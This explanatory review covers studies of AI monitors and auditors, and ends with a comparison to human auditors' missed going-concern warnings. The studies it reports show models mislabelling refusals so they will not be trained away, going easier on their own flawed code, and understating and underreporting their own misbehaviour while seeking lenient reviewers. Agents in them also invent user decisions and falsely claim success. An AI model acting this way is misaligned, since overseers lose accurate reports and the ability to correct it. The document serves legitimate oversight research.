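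This is the experience of one researcher, Greenblatt, who says his way of using the models probably makes the problems more common. He gives them unusually hard tasks whose results are difficult to check, and often lets them run for a long time. He also estimated about a 70% chance that these particular problems would be greatly reduced within a year.

Serious overselling is much less common in everyday programming. Researchers used Claude Opus 5 to judge 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe cases in just under 2%. In one session, an agent was supposed to interview the user about a project, but its tool for asking questions was broken and returned sixteen empty answers. The agent invented the user's decisions and saved them in a file for other agents to rely on. A reviewer who saw only the file would have had little reason to doubt it.

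That estimate also depends on an AI judge. To limit false alarms, the researchers had GPT-5.6 Sol challenge every verdict of "severe" by making the best case that the agent had not oversold its work. They then examined the disagreements and revised the judge's instructions. They paid less attention to severe cases the judge might have missed, so the true rate could be higher.

### When the verdict has consequences

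None of these accounts shows whether the reviewer was persuaded or recognised the right answer and reported something else. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, came closer to telling the two apart with a simulated task. They showed AI judges 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an instruction on ethical grounds. Some instructions involved experiments designed to cause distress in AI models, and others involved surveillance of citizens. The judges had to say whether the model had followed its operator's instructions, and the correct label was "non-compliant".

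The team kept the transcripts the same and changed what it told the judge about how its label would be used. In one version, transcripts labelled non-compliant would serve as negative examples in training, which would discourage future models from refusing. In another, transcripts labelled compliant would serve as the negative examples. A third version mentioned no such consequence.

Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 86% of calls when the correct label would be used to train refusals away. The rate fell to 17% when the prompt reversed this consequence and to 28% when the prompt left it out. For Claude Opus 4.8, reversing the consequence cut wrong labels from 74% to 3%. A general inability to recognise refusals can't explain changes this large. In some of its written reasoning, the judge acknowledged that the correct label was "non-compliant", objected to how the label would be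 used, and answered "compliant".

A stricter definition of compliance reduced Mythos Preview's wrong labels from 86% to 7%, but the model then failed to give a valid label in 76% of calls. Across the Claude judges, most such failures were deliberate refusals. With the same definition, Opus 4.8 gave the correct label 92% of the time. When Lynch and colleagues kept the original definition but let judges decline, the Claude judges mostly declined, but they still gave the wrong label in 4% to 27% of calls, depending on the model.

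The same thing happened when an agent conducted a full simulated audit and then wrote a report on the model it had tested. When labelling the model non-compliant would lead to training that removed its refusals, Claude Opus 4.6 gave the wrong label in all ten of its audits, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in seven of ten, and GPT-5.4 in none. When the consequence was reversed, none of the 30 audits ended in a wrong label. One of Opus 4.6's reports described a refusal accurately but labelled the model compliant, so software that used only the label would have recorded the opposite of what happened.

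The judges in this experiment protected conduct that they treated as right, so the experiment does not show that they would hide conduct they considered wrong, such as theft or sabotage. The team had also chosen transcripts involving values that Claude models tend to defend. Judges from other developers gave the wrong label in only 1% to 14% of calls under the same conditions, but they might do worse on transcripts chosen to involve their own values.

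METR reports no sign that its analysts considered what their verdicts would be used for. The analyst may therefore have given a charitable account of the stolen credentials for some other reason, such as its long exposure to the agents' reasoning or its similarity to the agents it was judging.

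## Do AI monitors go easier on their own work?

In nearly all the controlled tests described so far, monitors judged somebody else's work. In practice, developers often ask an agent to check its own work, for example by having a coding agent review a change before submitting it. Adding this check to the same conversation is easy and takes little extra compute, because the model has already processed the material. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested whether models judge their own work more leniently in this setup in *Self-Attribution Bias*.

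### The same action in three positions

A conversation with a language model alternates between the user's turns and the assistant's turns, and the model writes the assistant's turns. Khullar and colleagues took actions that models had produced and asked for a rating in three formats:

- In a fresh context, the action appears in the user's message at the start of a new conversation, with no sign that the model wrote it.
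- In the later-turn format, the action appears in an earlier assistant turn, and the user then asks the model to rate it.
- In the same-turn format, the model produces the action and rates it within a single response.

The team used ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. In one task, the models wrote patches (code changes) for real software bugs and rated from 0 to 10 how likely each patch was to be correct, which the team could check by running the software's tests. In another, the team planted comments in the code that posed as notes from the project's maintainers and pushed the model towards insecure changes. The team kept only the patches in which the model had followed those comments, then asked for a risk rating or a decision on whether to approve the pull request (the proposal to merge the change). The computer-use tasks included a simulated office in which the model could email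 confidential documents to outsiders.

The main measure for the bug fixes was the AUROC (another name for the AUC in Kezendirane's experiment), which is the chance that the monitor scores a random working patch higher than a random broken one. It was 0.99 in a fresh context, 0.92 in a later turn and 0.89 in the same turn. Out of 100 such pairs, the monitor would misrank about one in a fresh context, eight in a later turn and eleven in the same turn.

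The monitor's ratings rose more for broken patches than for working ones, so it became both more lenient and worse at telling the two apart. Requiring a higher score would therefore not fully correct for the bias.

The effect on decisions could be large. In one setting, presenting a patch as the monitor's own work made the monitor five times as likely to approve it when it followed the planted instructions. In the office simulation, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a real document leak 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh context, but 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. Reversals in the other direction, with harsher ratings for a model's own actions, were five to ten times rarer, so random variation can't explain the pattern. Every model showed the bias on at least one task, but not on all of them.

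### Neither a label nor more thought makes much difference

Telling a model that it wrote a patch had little effect on its ratings, which counts against the obvious explanation that the model protects work it knows is its own. When Khullar and colleagues kept the patch in the user's message and changed only the stated author, a model's average rating typically varied by no more than half a point on the ten-point scale.

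Other tests of stated authorship had mostly similar results. When Anthropic told its models that Claude had written a transcript, Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 shifted their ratings by less than 0.2 points out of 10, according to *Section 4b*, an online summary of the company's system card. Two other models, Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6, showed more favouritism. In a similar test described in *The Quiet Bundling*, coding agents graded 25 pieces of Python code with randomly assigned author labels and did not meaningfully favour code labelled as coming from their own company's model.

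Khullar and colleagues found that letting Claude Sonnet 4 do more hidden reasoning before rating insecure code didn't consistently reduce the bias either. Hasty reading is therefore unlikely to be the main cause. The bias did sometimes weaken with longer reasoning, possibly because the conversation then looked less like the one in which the model had written the code.

The bias was strongest only when the action appeared in the assistant's turn and the model had actually produced it. Developers can easily miss this bias because they usually test a monitor on stored examples written by people or other models. Even if they present these examples as the monitor's own work, the monitor didn't write them. When Claude Sonnet 4 monitored GPT-5's work, the AUROC stayed at 0.99 in both the later-turn and same-turn formats. A developer who chose an approval cut-off from those results would let through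 more bad patches than expected once the monitor started reviewing its own patches.

Khullar and colleagues also found the bias with fixed examples, in 200 scripted computer-use situations, such as phishing emails, that the models had not written. With fixed essays, however, seven of the ten models rated the text as more harmful when the conversation presented it as theirs. Gemma 3 27B's ratings were 2.4 points harsher, while Claude 3.5 Haiku's were 0.7 points more lenient. A developer who tested only essays might conclude that most models judge their own work more harshly than other work.

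The experiments don't establish what causes the bias. Khullar and colleagues compare it to commitment bias, people's tendency to defend a course of action because they started it. Auditors can have the same trouble with their earlier judgments. The researchers also point out that the result resembles collusion, in which a misaligned monitor deliberately covers for a copy of itself. Ordinary models produce a similar pattern with no sign of a plan, so a lenient self-review is weak evidence of collusion. The tasks were short, so the size of the effect in an agent that has worked for hours is unknown.

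### Leniency that survives a fresh context

Moving the review to a new conversation removes the cues behind self-attribution bias, but the model may still favour its own work because of what the work is like. This tendency to rate one's own output, or output that resembles it, above equally good work by others is called self-preference. To test for it, researchers change the author and keep the presentation the same, whereas tests of self-attribution bias change only how the conversation presents the same work.

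Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, ran a large experiment of the second kind at Amazon. Each of ten coding models reviewed 109 wrong implementations by every model, including itself, along with a correct implementation of each request by the same model that wrote the wrong one. The reviewers worked in fresh environments, could write and run tests, and were not told who had written the code. All of them were poor at telling correct code from wrong code, and several were more lenient towards their own mistakes.

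| Reviewer | Own wrong code accepted | Other authors' wrong code accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Three GPT models | 68–82% | 37–52% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91% | 75% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 94% | 88% |
| GLM-5.3 | 98% | 94% |

The other four reviewers showed no clear difference, but most of them accepted so much wrong code from everyone that they had little room to be more lenient with their own.

The GPT models also rejected less of their own correct code (14–34%) than of other authors' correct code (45–61%). They accepted their own code about 30 percentage points more often, whether it was right or wrong. The models seem to have applied a lower standard for approval to their own work, with little change in their already weak ability to detect mistakes. Khullar and colleagues instead found that self-attribution raised the ratings of bad code most.

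Part of the gap may arise because each model had already checked its own code before reviewing it. An agent in this benchmark submits its work when it judges the work finished, so a second review by the same model is likely to repeat the checks that missed the mistake. Code from other authors had passed only those authors' checks, not the reviewer's. This could produce a gap even if models don't favour their own work.

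Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) found something similar in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, a study of 37 open models answering mathematics, logic and knowledge questions. They measured how much accuracy would improve if a system kept only the answers that a checking model accepted. For example, if a model answers 60% of questions correctly and 75% of the accepted answers are correct, the gain is 15 percentage points. Stronger reasoning models gained almost nothing from checking their own answers. They often checked themselves while solving the problem. Phrases such as "let me check" or "wait" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1–2% for older families, so the mistakes that remained were probably ones the models couldn't easily detect.

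Self-attribution bias probably doesn't explain why METR's analysts were lenient, since they were separate agents reading transcripts that came mostly from other models. Self-preference might have affected how they judged the few agents that were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. That model is also one of the three GPT reviewers in Cuadron and Gupta's experiment, but approving faulty code is a different task from excusing stolen credentials.

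### Is a sibling model a safer reviewer?

A company that wants a second opinion may prefer to use another of its own models, because this avoids sending confidential transcripts to a competitor. Lu and colleagues tested this kind of pairing and found that, for the strongest reasoning models, checking by a different model family improved results the most, followed by checking within the family and then self-checking. As models got better at solving problems, they became more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves and other models in their family, but slightly less likely to accept them from other families. Training in reasoning strengthened this pattern. Even across families, reviewers accepted more wrong answers from models whose solutions resembled their own.

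A likely reason is that models from the same developer tend to make the same mistakes, as *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found. It also found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend. Using a monitor from another developer therefore gives some independence, but perhaps less as models improve.

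Studies also provide evidence that models favour their siblings when grading the quality of answers. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 favoured two older Claude models by about 6 and 8 points, after allowing for human preferences and the verdicts of unrelated judges. In *K-Bench* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol ranked its sibling GPT-5.6 Luna second of nine models on scientific tasks, while the other two judges ranked it fourth. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) found that judges favoured related models in every family it tested. About 61% of this effect disappeared after accounting for how predictable the text was to the judge, so much of the favouritism seems to come from familiar wording.

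Favouritism can matter for a monitor even when it doesn't change a ranking. *GAUGE* (2026) found that a Claude Opus 4.8 judge raised Claude agents' scores by an extra 0.75 points out of 7, relative to a GPT-5.5 judge, though the two judges largely agreed on which agents were best. Someone choosing between agents could ignore this, but a monitor that flags everything below a fixed score would miss cases that the shift moved above the threshold.

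Other studies found little or no favouritism in some judges. In *M-GATE* (2026), judges from Anthropic and OpenAI showed a negligible preference for their own makers' models, and the overall preference came mainly from Google's judge. *aipsy-judge* (2026) found that Gemini scored its own answers almost a full point higher than the other judges did, while GPT-5 and Claude were slightly harsh on their own. A judge may also score its own maker's models higher because they are better. In *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026), a Claude judge scored Claude models 0.34 points above the rest, but judges from OpenAI and Google also scored them higher, by similar amounts.

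Some apparent self-preference is just poor judgment. A model that gets a question wrong may also fail to recognise the right answer, and will then seem to favour its own answer even if authorship has no effect. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) corrected for this by comparing a judge's votes for itself with its votes for another model on questions the judge had got wrong. After this correction, only 51% of the examples in earlier findings remained statistically significant.

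A reviewer's ability can matter more than which company made it, so replacing a strong reviewer with a weaker one from another company can make the code worse. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 reviewed and corrected solutions to 116 programming problems without running the code. GPT-5.5's drafts passed 71.6% of the time, which rose to 84.5% after it reviewed them itself and 89.7% after Claude did. Claude's drafts passed 91.4% of the time both before and after self-review, but only 82.8% after GPT-5.5 revised them.

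Between reviewers of similar ability, the evidence favours one from a different company. Another model from the same company is probably somewhat better than a second copy of the model under review, but it shares some of that model's blind spots. The evidence comes from studies of wrong answers, faulty code and answer quality, so a monitor looking for deliberate misconduct might behave differently.

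### Asking agents to report themselves

Self-review can also happen during a task, if the agent has a way to report its own misconduct. Golchin and Wetter (2026) tested this at Labelbox, which supplies AI training data, in *Monitorability Disposition in Large Reasoning Models*. They gave four models tools for reporting to an AI or human monitor, and instructed them to report any misbehaviour. The tasks could lead the models to rely on a planted hint or leaked answer, or to tailor advice to a personal detail such as the user's age. A separate model, GPT-5, read each full session and decided whether there was something to report.

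When using the tools was optional, the models filed reports in about 16% of the cases that GPT-5 thought warranted one. When they had to use at least one tool, the number of reports rose to about 87% of the number of warranted cases, and when their evaluation depended on using a tool, it reached 147%. A figure above 100% shows that the models also filed reports when GPT-5 had found nothing wrong, so these percentages are not catch rates. Under the mandatory rule, gpt-oss-120b reported itself in 72% of runs, although GPT-5 found misbehaviour in only 57%.

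The models also understated the severity of the problems they reported. In Golchin and Wetter's breakdown of severity ratings, GPT-5 rated 478 of the reported cases as medium or high severity, and the models had labelled 474 of those as low. So the models did report serious cases, although Golchin and Wetter write that they never reported high-severity misbehaviour. A company that sorted these reports by severity would have ranked almost all the serious ones last.

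Given a choice of monitors, most models preferred the AI to the human. When the options included junior, senior and lead human reviewers, the models mostly chose the AI or the junior reviewer and almost never the lead. Golchin and Wetter conclude that models seek out the most lenient monitor. Alternatively, a model that has labelled its conduct as minor may choose a junior reviewer to avoid bothering someone senior, as an employee might.

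The low reporting rate is also weaker evidence of unwillingness than it appears. Golchin and Wetter argue that the models are good at using tools, so a failure to report must reflect unwillingness. But a model also has to recognise that a hint influenced its answer, and models' accounts of their own reasoning are unreliable. GPT-5's verdicts are debatable too, because it counted tailoring financial advice to a 68-year-old's age as misbehaviour, when many people would call that good advice. These models had no special training to report themselves, although other teams have tried training models to admit their faults.

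## Can the monitored agent's own account change the verdict?

Monitors often read an agent's own account of its work as well as the record of what it did. METR's analysts adopted an agent's viewpoint after reading its reasoning, but METR did not test whether the reasoning was the cause. Two experiments come closer to showing whether an agent's account can change the verdict. In one, the audited agent could reply to the auditor's first verdict. In the other, an auditor read either several agents' reports about a fault or the documents behind those reports.

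### Confident claims of success

Agents' accounts of their own work are often wrong. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, examined 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations in which agents handled tasks such as changing bookings and processing refunds. A check of the final database showed that 1,730 of the attempts had failed, and in 36% of these failures the agent's last message claimed success. For example, an agent might confirm a refund that the database had no record of. *PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation* (2026) describes a much smaller check of ten fixes that agents said they had made, in which 40% of the claims about code were false.

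Advani asked five models to judge a sample of the customer-service conversations. Their best AUROC for telling false claims of success from real successes was only 0.65. Confident claims raised the judges' completion scores by about 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, whether or not the agent had done the task.

The judges still did poorly when the agent's last message was hidden, and none scored above 0.65. In a second set of tasks, the agents left only a list of actions with no closing message, and the judges did even worse, at 0.54. They seem to have taken a long list of actions as a sign of success. By contrast, a simple classifier trained on the words in the customer-service conversations reached 0.83 on tasks it had not seen. The conversations therefore contained useful evidence that the judges failed to use, and they relied on the agent's confident message instead.

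### A reply with no new evidence

An auditor that reads the agent's account from the start may never form its own view. *Who Audits the Auditors?*, a post by Rohit Krishnan on the blog Strange Loop Canon, describes a test in which the auditor reached a verdict before hearing the agent's account. Any change in the verdict could then be compared with what the agent had added.

The test had 150 cases about purchasing, exceptions to access rules, and model cards (documents that describe an AI model's performance and limits). In each case, an AI actor had to justify a decision under a written policy. Krishnan gave the actor some valid evidence, but not enough to meet one of the policy's requirements. An AI auditor gave a private first verdict, the actor replied in most cases, and the auditor then gave a final verdict. Krishnan counted a false compliance when the auditor first called the decision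 suspicious or non-compliant, then called it compliant, with or without caveats, even though the actor had added no new valid evidence.

When the actor did not reply, there was no false compliance in 25 cases. When it did, the rate was about 12%.

In one case, the actor wanted to certify a model whose overall score was high enough for release but which had done poorly for one group of small-business customers. Under the policy, such a weakness counted against certification unless the company had disclosed it or had an approved way of dealing with it. The auditor noticed that the evidence did not show whether either exception applied. The actor admitted this gap but proposed certifying the model with the weakness disclosed and leaving the rest to later tests. The auditor approved the decision after a reply of this kind in about one case in eight.

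After the reply, the missing evidence went from being a reason to withhold approval to being a caveat attached to it. The report still mentions the problem and may seem more careful than a plain approval, but the company can now go ahead without meeting the requirement. Krishnan calls this "caveat laundering". Auditing's ban on conditional going-concern warnings addresses a similar weakness.

The auditor had already found the gap, so poor detection can't explain these reversals. But the auditor may have been sincerely persuaded, and in some cases it may have been right. In the model-card case, the policy accepted weaknesses that the company had disclosed, so a promise to disclose this one was arguably relevant. Krishnan doesn't say whether the scorer that decided what counted as new evidence was a person or a model. If it was a model, it may also have had trouble telling evidence from explanation.

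The groups are also small. If the true rate of false compliance without a reply were 12%, a group of 25 cases would still contain none about 4% of the time. Krishnan then added a reminder telling the auditor to stay independent, accept legitimate clarifications, and not treat a confident or polished explanation as evidence. The rate fell from 12% to 4%, but Krishnan doesn't give the number of cases behind either figure. With 25 cases in each group, that would be a drop from three cases to one, which could easily be chance. With 125 in each, it would be a drop from fifteen to five, which would be much better evidence that the reminder helped.

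The remaining failures were all in the model-card cases, mostly where the auditor had the raw evidence and the actor could see the auditor's full reasoning. Krishnan suggests that seeing the reasoning let the actor address the exact question the auditor had left open. Having the evidence did not prevent these failures when the dispute was about what the evidence meant.

Every case in the test lacked necessary evidence, so the test could not show whether replies also help auditors withdraw false alarms. Sometimes a reply should have that effect, which is one reason financial auditors have to consider management's plans. Krishnan suggests a rule that would still allow this. Under it, an auditor who has found a requirement unmet may approve only if the actor supplies evidence that meets it or the auditor explains why it doesn't apply. But Krishnan thinks the rule may be too strict, because a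 new analysis of the same facts can be a good reason to change a verdict.

### Do challenges steer a judge or just unsettle it?

*Stability vs. Manipulability* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) is a more controlled test of what happens when someone disputes a verdict. Two older models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, chose the better answer from pairs of answers to 100 prompts. Their choices were very stable when the researchers repeated the question or neutrally asked them to reconsider, but 49% of verdicts reversed when the researchers argued for the rejected answer. The models reported high confidence even in verdicts they later reversed, so a monitor's stated confidence would be a poor guide to which flags it will stand by when challenged.

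A second test casts doubt on simple deference as the explanation. Dutta and Moharir chose which answer to argue for without regard to the judge's first verdict, so some challenges supported the answer the judge had already chosen. About 19% of the verdicts changed, but overall the challenges moved verdicts no closer to the answer argued for than a neutral request to reconsider did. The challenges seem to have made the verdicts less stable without consistently shifting them toward that answer.

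A monitor that is equally willing to reverse flags and passes can still become lenient if only its flags are challenged. This is likely because an agent has no reason to dispute a pass. Suppose a monitor reverses 10% of its verdicts when challenged, whether they are flags or passes. If the agent challenges every flag and no passes, the monitor will withdraw 10% of its flags, including some correct ones, and will never turn a pass into a flag. Krishnan's auditors were in a similar position, because an actor seeking approval would always push against a suspicious verdict.

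### An auditor that reads reports

Sometimes a monitor has little besides agents' accounts to go on. When several companies' agents handle parts of the same job, there may be no shared log of what they did. Arslan (2026), in *Audit Without Verification*, simulated this with a supply chain of six agents, which handled raw-material certification, manufacture, inspection, freight, distribution and retail. Each agent could see only what its own company's tools allowed. In the main cases, Arslan planted one defect at one of the first five steps, either a quantity that contradicted earlier figures or a missing record. Each agent then reported whether it had found a problem, what kind it was, where it seemed to have started, and why.

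The auditor, a separate model (Qwen3-30B), had to name the step where the defect entered. It read either the agents' reports and the initial documentation, or the raw documentation of the same case. GPT-4.1 Mini played all six agents in one set of chains, and Claude Haiku 4.5 played them in another.

In about 60% of the GPT-4.1 Mini cases, no agent named the true source. In those cases, the auditor found the source 4.1% of the time from the reports and 60.3% of the time from the raw documentation. Picking one of the five possible steps at random would have been right 20% of the time. The auditor did worse than chance with the reports because it nearly always chose a step the agents had suggested. The GPT-4.1 Mini agents were also strongly biased toward blaming the first step.

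Reports and raw documents differ in many ways, so this comparison doesn't show which difference mattered. Arslan therefore gave the auditor the same reports with only the line naming the suspected source deleted, leaving in the agents' alarms, descriptions and evidence. The table divides the cases by whether any agent had named the true source.

| Agents in the chain | Did an agent name the true source? | Auditor's accuracy with the line | Accuracy without it |
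|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | No | 4.1% | 45.2% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | Yes | 70.5% | 55.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | No | 8.7% | 35.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Yes | 80.6% | 71.6% |

The deleted line caused much of the failure, since the remaining evidence was often enough to find the source. But the line also carried useful information, so removing it made the auditor less accurate when an agent had been right.

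### When is it worth hiding the agents' conclusion?

Whether removing the line helps overall depends on how often the agents are wrong. Arslan writes the overall change in accuracy, Δ, as a weighted average of the changes in the two kinds of case:

Δ = P(wrong) × Δ_wrong + P(right) × Δ_right

Here "wrong" means that no agent named the true source. For GPT-4.1 Mini, that describes 59.5% of the cases in the table, which gives

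0.595 × 41.2 − 0.405 × 14.7 ≈ +18.6 percentage points.

For Claude Haiku 4.5, the agents were wrong in only 27.2% of cases, and the gain nearly disappears:

0.272 × 26.7 − 0.728 × 9.0 ≈ +0.7 points.

Arslan's overall results for Claude Haiku 4.5 show almost no change, as the formula predicts. For GPT-4.1 Mini, they show a gain of 9.5 points, from 26.0% to 35.5%, which is much smaller than 18.6 points. Arslan doesn't explain the difference, so the 18.6 points are better read as an illustration of the formula than as the measured benefit.

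The formula also gives a break-even point. If *x* is the share of cases in which the agents are wrong, hiding GPT-4.1 Mini's conclusions helps when 41.2*x* > 14.7(1 − *x*), or when *x* is above about 26%. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the break-even point is about 25%. A company could estimate *x* by planting known faults in test cases, but it would also need to measure the gains and losses with its own auditor.

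Those gains and losses vary a lot. When Arslan repeated the test with GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5 as auditors, removing the line raised accuracy by 8.5 to 39 points where the agents were wrong and lowered it by 1.5 to 30 points where they were right. On the GPT-4.1 Mini chains, GPT-5 found the true source in only 28% of the "wrong" cases without the line, compared with 45% for the smaller Qwen model, so a more capable auditor was not necessarily more independent. In a second simulation, where software passed through several vendors, removing the line helped even more and had no clear downside.

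### Silence with nothing to report

In another test, Arslan told the auditor that there might or might not be a defect. In 7,996 cases with no defect and no alarm from any agent, the auditor never alleged a defect. Arslan takes this as evidence that the auditor raises almost nothing itself and mainly relays what the agents report, but a perfect auditor would also have been silent in these cases.

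Arslan gives no separate figure for the cases that matter, those in which there was a defect and every agent stayed silent. Across all the defective cases, with and without alarms, the auditor missed more than half of the defects, reporting one 42% of the time for the GPT-4.1 Mini chains and 40% for the Claude Haiku 4.5 chains. These figures don't show how often it reported a defect when no agent had raised an alarm.

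False alarms provide better evidence that the auditor relied on the agents. When an agent wrongly raised an alarm in a sound Claude Haiku 4.5 case, the auditor agreed that there was a defect 75% of the time, compared with the 40% of defective cases in which it reported a defect. There were only 281 of these false alarms, and the figure for GPT-4.1 Mini was lower, at 35%. Even so, an agent's alarm could apparently influence the auditor more than the presence of a defect.

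The auditor also deferred to its instructions. When an earlier prompt stated that there was a defect, the auditor agreed in 62% and 83% of the sound, silent cases from the two kinds of chain. The figure was zero when the prompt left the question open.

Arslan had designed the study to answer a different question, about shared responsibility. Before collecting the data, Arslan registered a prediction that agents would get worse at raising alarms when told that flagging problems was everyone's job, and that this effect would grow as the six steps were divided among more companies. Neither set of chains supported the prediction, though each involved 345,600 model requests. The difference between individual and shared responsibility did not grow reliably as the number of companies rose from one to three to six.

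Agents told that they were individually responsible were slightly better at separating defective cases from sound ones, by a fairly steady 4 to 6 points, but Arslan had not planned this comparison. For GPT-4.1 Mini, the benefit was clear only with the most emphatic of three wordings. The study offers weak evidence that individual responsibility helps, and no evidence that agents become more reluctant to raise alarms as more companies share a task.

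### Following whatever account is supplied

Krishnan's auditors became too lenient, while Arslan's often blamed the wrong company or accepted a false alarm. In both experiments, the auditor's verdict followed the account it was given. Following the account makes a monitor lenient only when the account is reassuring, but agents' accounts of their own work often are, as the false claims of success in Advani's study show. Arslan also found three cheaper models that raised no alarm in 300 calls each on defective cases, so an auditor of a chain built on one of them would have read only reassuring accounts.

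An agent can give a reassuring account without trying to deceive anyone. In Strange Loop Canon's *Aligned Agents Still Build Misaligned Organisations*, Krishnan simulated a company in which five agents with different jobs dealt with a customer's service outage. The finance agent attributed the outage to "release timing" and left out a decision to hold an approval. The engineering agent worked from that description, and the operations agent worked from engineering's. By the sixth round, the cause was missing from the company's records, although all five agents had received decisive evidence in the fifth. The billing system wrongly showed that the outage clock had stopped, which hid that the customer's case was due for a credit and a review. A single agent given the same scenario did not make this mistake. Krishnan had to try several scenarios before finding one that produced the effect, so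 the simulation shows that it can happen but not how often.

An auditor who read only those records would have had little chance of finding the cause. *Evidence Lock Before Commitment* (Singh, 2026) provides some support for going back to the original material. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 judged pairs of answers, and they agreed with human preferences 4 to 6 percentage points less often when they saw only evidence they had extracted earlier than when they judged the answers directly. *Paranoid Monitors* found that, for very long agent transcripts, monitors did better with summaries than with the full text, but only when the summaries were tailored to the violation in question.

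## How often do auditors fail to warn before a company collapses?

For decades, about half of the American public companies that went bankrupt had received no going-concern warning in their last audit report. *There's No Place Like Home*, a study of how an auditor's home state affects its warnings, cites research from 1989, 1995 and 2005 for that figure. More recent counts mostly range from about a fifth to three quarters, depending on the country, the period and which failures the researchers include. Many of the companies that failed without a warning had not looked close to failure, and most of the companies that did get a warning survived the following year. A missing warning therefore does not by itself show that the auditor saw trouble and kept quiet, even though auditors can see a company's books and question its managers.

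### Spotting trouble and reporting it

Mutchler (1983), in *A Multivariate Analysis of Auditor Decision Making*, studied how auditors identify companies that may not survive and how they decide whether to warn. Mutchler interviewed auditors, gave them questionnaires about the information they used, and built statistical models to reproduce the opinions auditors had issued. A model based on the financial ratios the auditors chose matched 85.6% of the opinions. Mutchler also repeated Kida's 1980 modelling on newer companies and got 76.7% accuracy, compared with Kida's 90%.

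Auditors' decisions therefore followed companies' finances fairly closely, but auditors may still have warned too rarely. If every auditor demanded far too much certainty before warning, a model could predict their opinions just as well, because it would learn the same high threshold. Judging whether the threshold was too high requires knowing what happened to the companies afterwards.

### How many failures had no warning

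Rickling, Bitter and West (2020), in *Going-Concern Decisions and the Global Financial Crisis*, studied 305 American companies that filed for bankruptcy between 2008 and 2014, within a year of an audit report. They left out financial companies and any company with no sign of distress, such as a loss or negative cash flow. Auditors had given no warning about 90 of the companies (30%).

The share of company collapses that auditors failed to warn about varied with the date of the audit report and the size of the audit firm. The largest firms, known as the Big Four, are Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC.

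| Date of audit report | All auditors | Big Four | Other firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2007 to August 2008 | 39% | 54% | 28% |
| September 2008 to June 2010 | 21% | 27% | 16% |
| July 2010 to June 2012 | 34% | 46% | 27% |
| July 2012 to May 2014 | 33% | 48% | 19% |

Missed warnings were least common during the financial crisis, although regulators and the business press complained at the time that auditors were warning too little. *The Global Financial Crisis* (2014) examined bankruptcies from 2004 to 2010 and found the same improvement after allowing for differences in the companies' condition.

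The Big Four had a much higher raw rate of missed warnings than smaller firms, but their bankrupt clients were also much larger, with average sales of about $2.3 billion compared with $86 million, and much less likely to have defaulted on a debt. Once Rickling and colleagues allowed for size, default and several other differences, the Big Four were slightly more likely than other firms to give a warning, though the evidence for this is weak. Ranking audit firms by their raw rates of missed warnings could therefore easily get the order backwards.

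British figures look worse. Of the 250 largest listed companies that collapsed between 2010 and 2022, three in four had no going-concern warning in the year before, according to James Brackley and Adam Leaver of the University of Sheffield's Audit Reform Lab. EY had warned about 20% of its collapsed clients, and firms outside the Big Four had warned about 17%. ICAEW, a professional body for accountants, objected that the research neglected the role of company directors and the government's decision to halt audit reform. The government abandoned the reform in January 2026 because of the cost to companies. Shareholder and business groups said this made further collapses without adequate warning more likely, according to Bloomberg Law's *UK Groups Warn Axing Audit Reform Risks More Corporate Collapses* (2026).

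The gap between the British and American figures doesn't mean British auditors are more than twice as reluctant. The Sheffield study chose the largest collapses, and in the American data larger companies were less likely to receive a warning even when other measures of their condition were the same. The American study also excluded 149 bankruptcies because the companies had no audit report from the previous year. The two countries also have different auditing rules.

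Counts of warnings are even harder to interpret. The Trusted Professional's *Number of Going Concern Opinions Decreased by 31% Since 2004* reports that American auditors issued 2,202 warnings for 2004, a peak of 2,853 for 2008, 1,896 for 2022 and 1,515 for 2023. Auditors may have become less willing to warn, but the count also falls when struggling companies disappear. In 2014, most of the fall came from companies that had received a warning the year before and then stopped filing accounts, not from companies that had recovered.

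### Collapses that surprised investors

Some of the largest failures came without a warning. An American Bankruptcy Institute article quotes a finding that 12 of the 20 largest American bankruptcies up to that time took place in 2001 and 2002, all after unqualified audit opinions. An unqualified opinion means the auditor considers the accounts fair, but it can still include a going-concern warning, so the finding doesn't show that all 12 companies went without one.

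The best-known British case is Carillion, a construction company that collapsed in January 2018. KPMG's last audit report on the company contained no going-concern warning. IPPR's *The truth tellers* (2021) reports that Carillion had 43,000 employees, and that it booked significant profits and paid large dividends until just before it failed. If a company's reported profits are misleading and its auditor accepts them, the auditor may see no reason to doubt its survival. In that case the auditor has failed to check the accounts properly, and being more willing to issue warnings would not fix the problem.

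Banks can fail especially fast. Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, about two weeks after KPMG signed an audit report with no going-concern warning. Signature Bank, which KPMG had also audited without giving a warning, failed two days later. Silicon Valley Bank had already disclosed large unrealised losses on its bonds, so critics could reasonably say that the danger was visible, but the depositor run that brought it down took about two days. *Auditor Going Concern Opinions and Bank Systemic Risk* (Albrecht, Glendening and colleagues, 2020) describes similar complaints after the 2007–2009 crisis, when regulators and investor groups alleged that auditors had been reluctant to issue warnings about distressed banks.

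Famous collapses are a poor guide to how often auditors fail to warn. A collapse attracts attention partly because it surprises people, so a company that fails after years of warnings is less likely to become famous. With hindsight, investigators can pick out the loan or contract that caused a failure, but the auditor saw it among many others, and similar ones at other companies did no harm.

### Why most warnings turn out to be false

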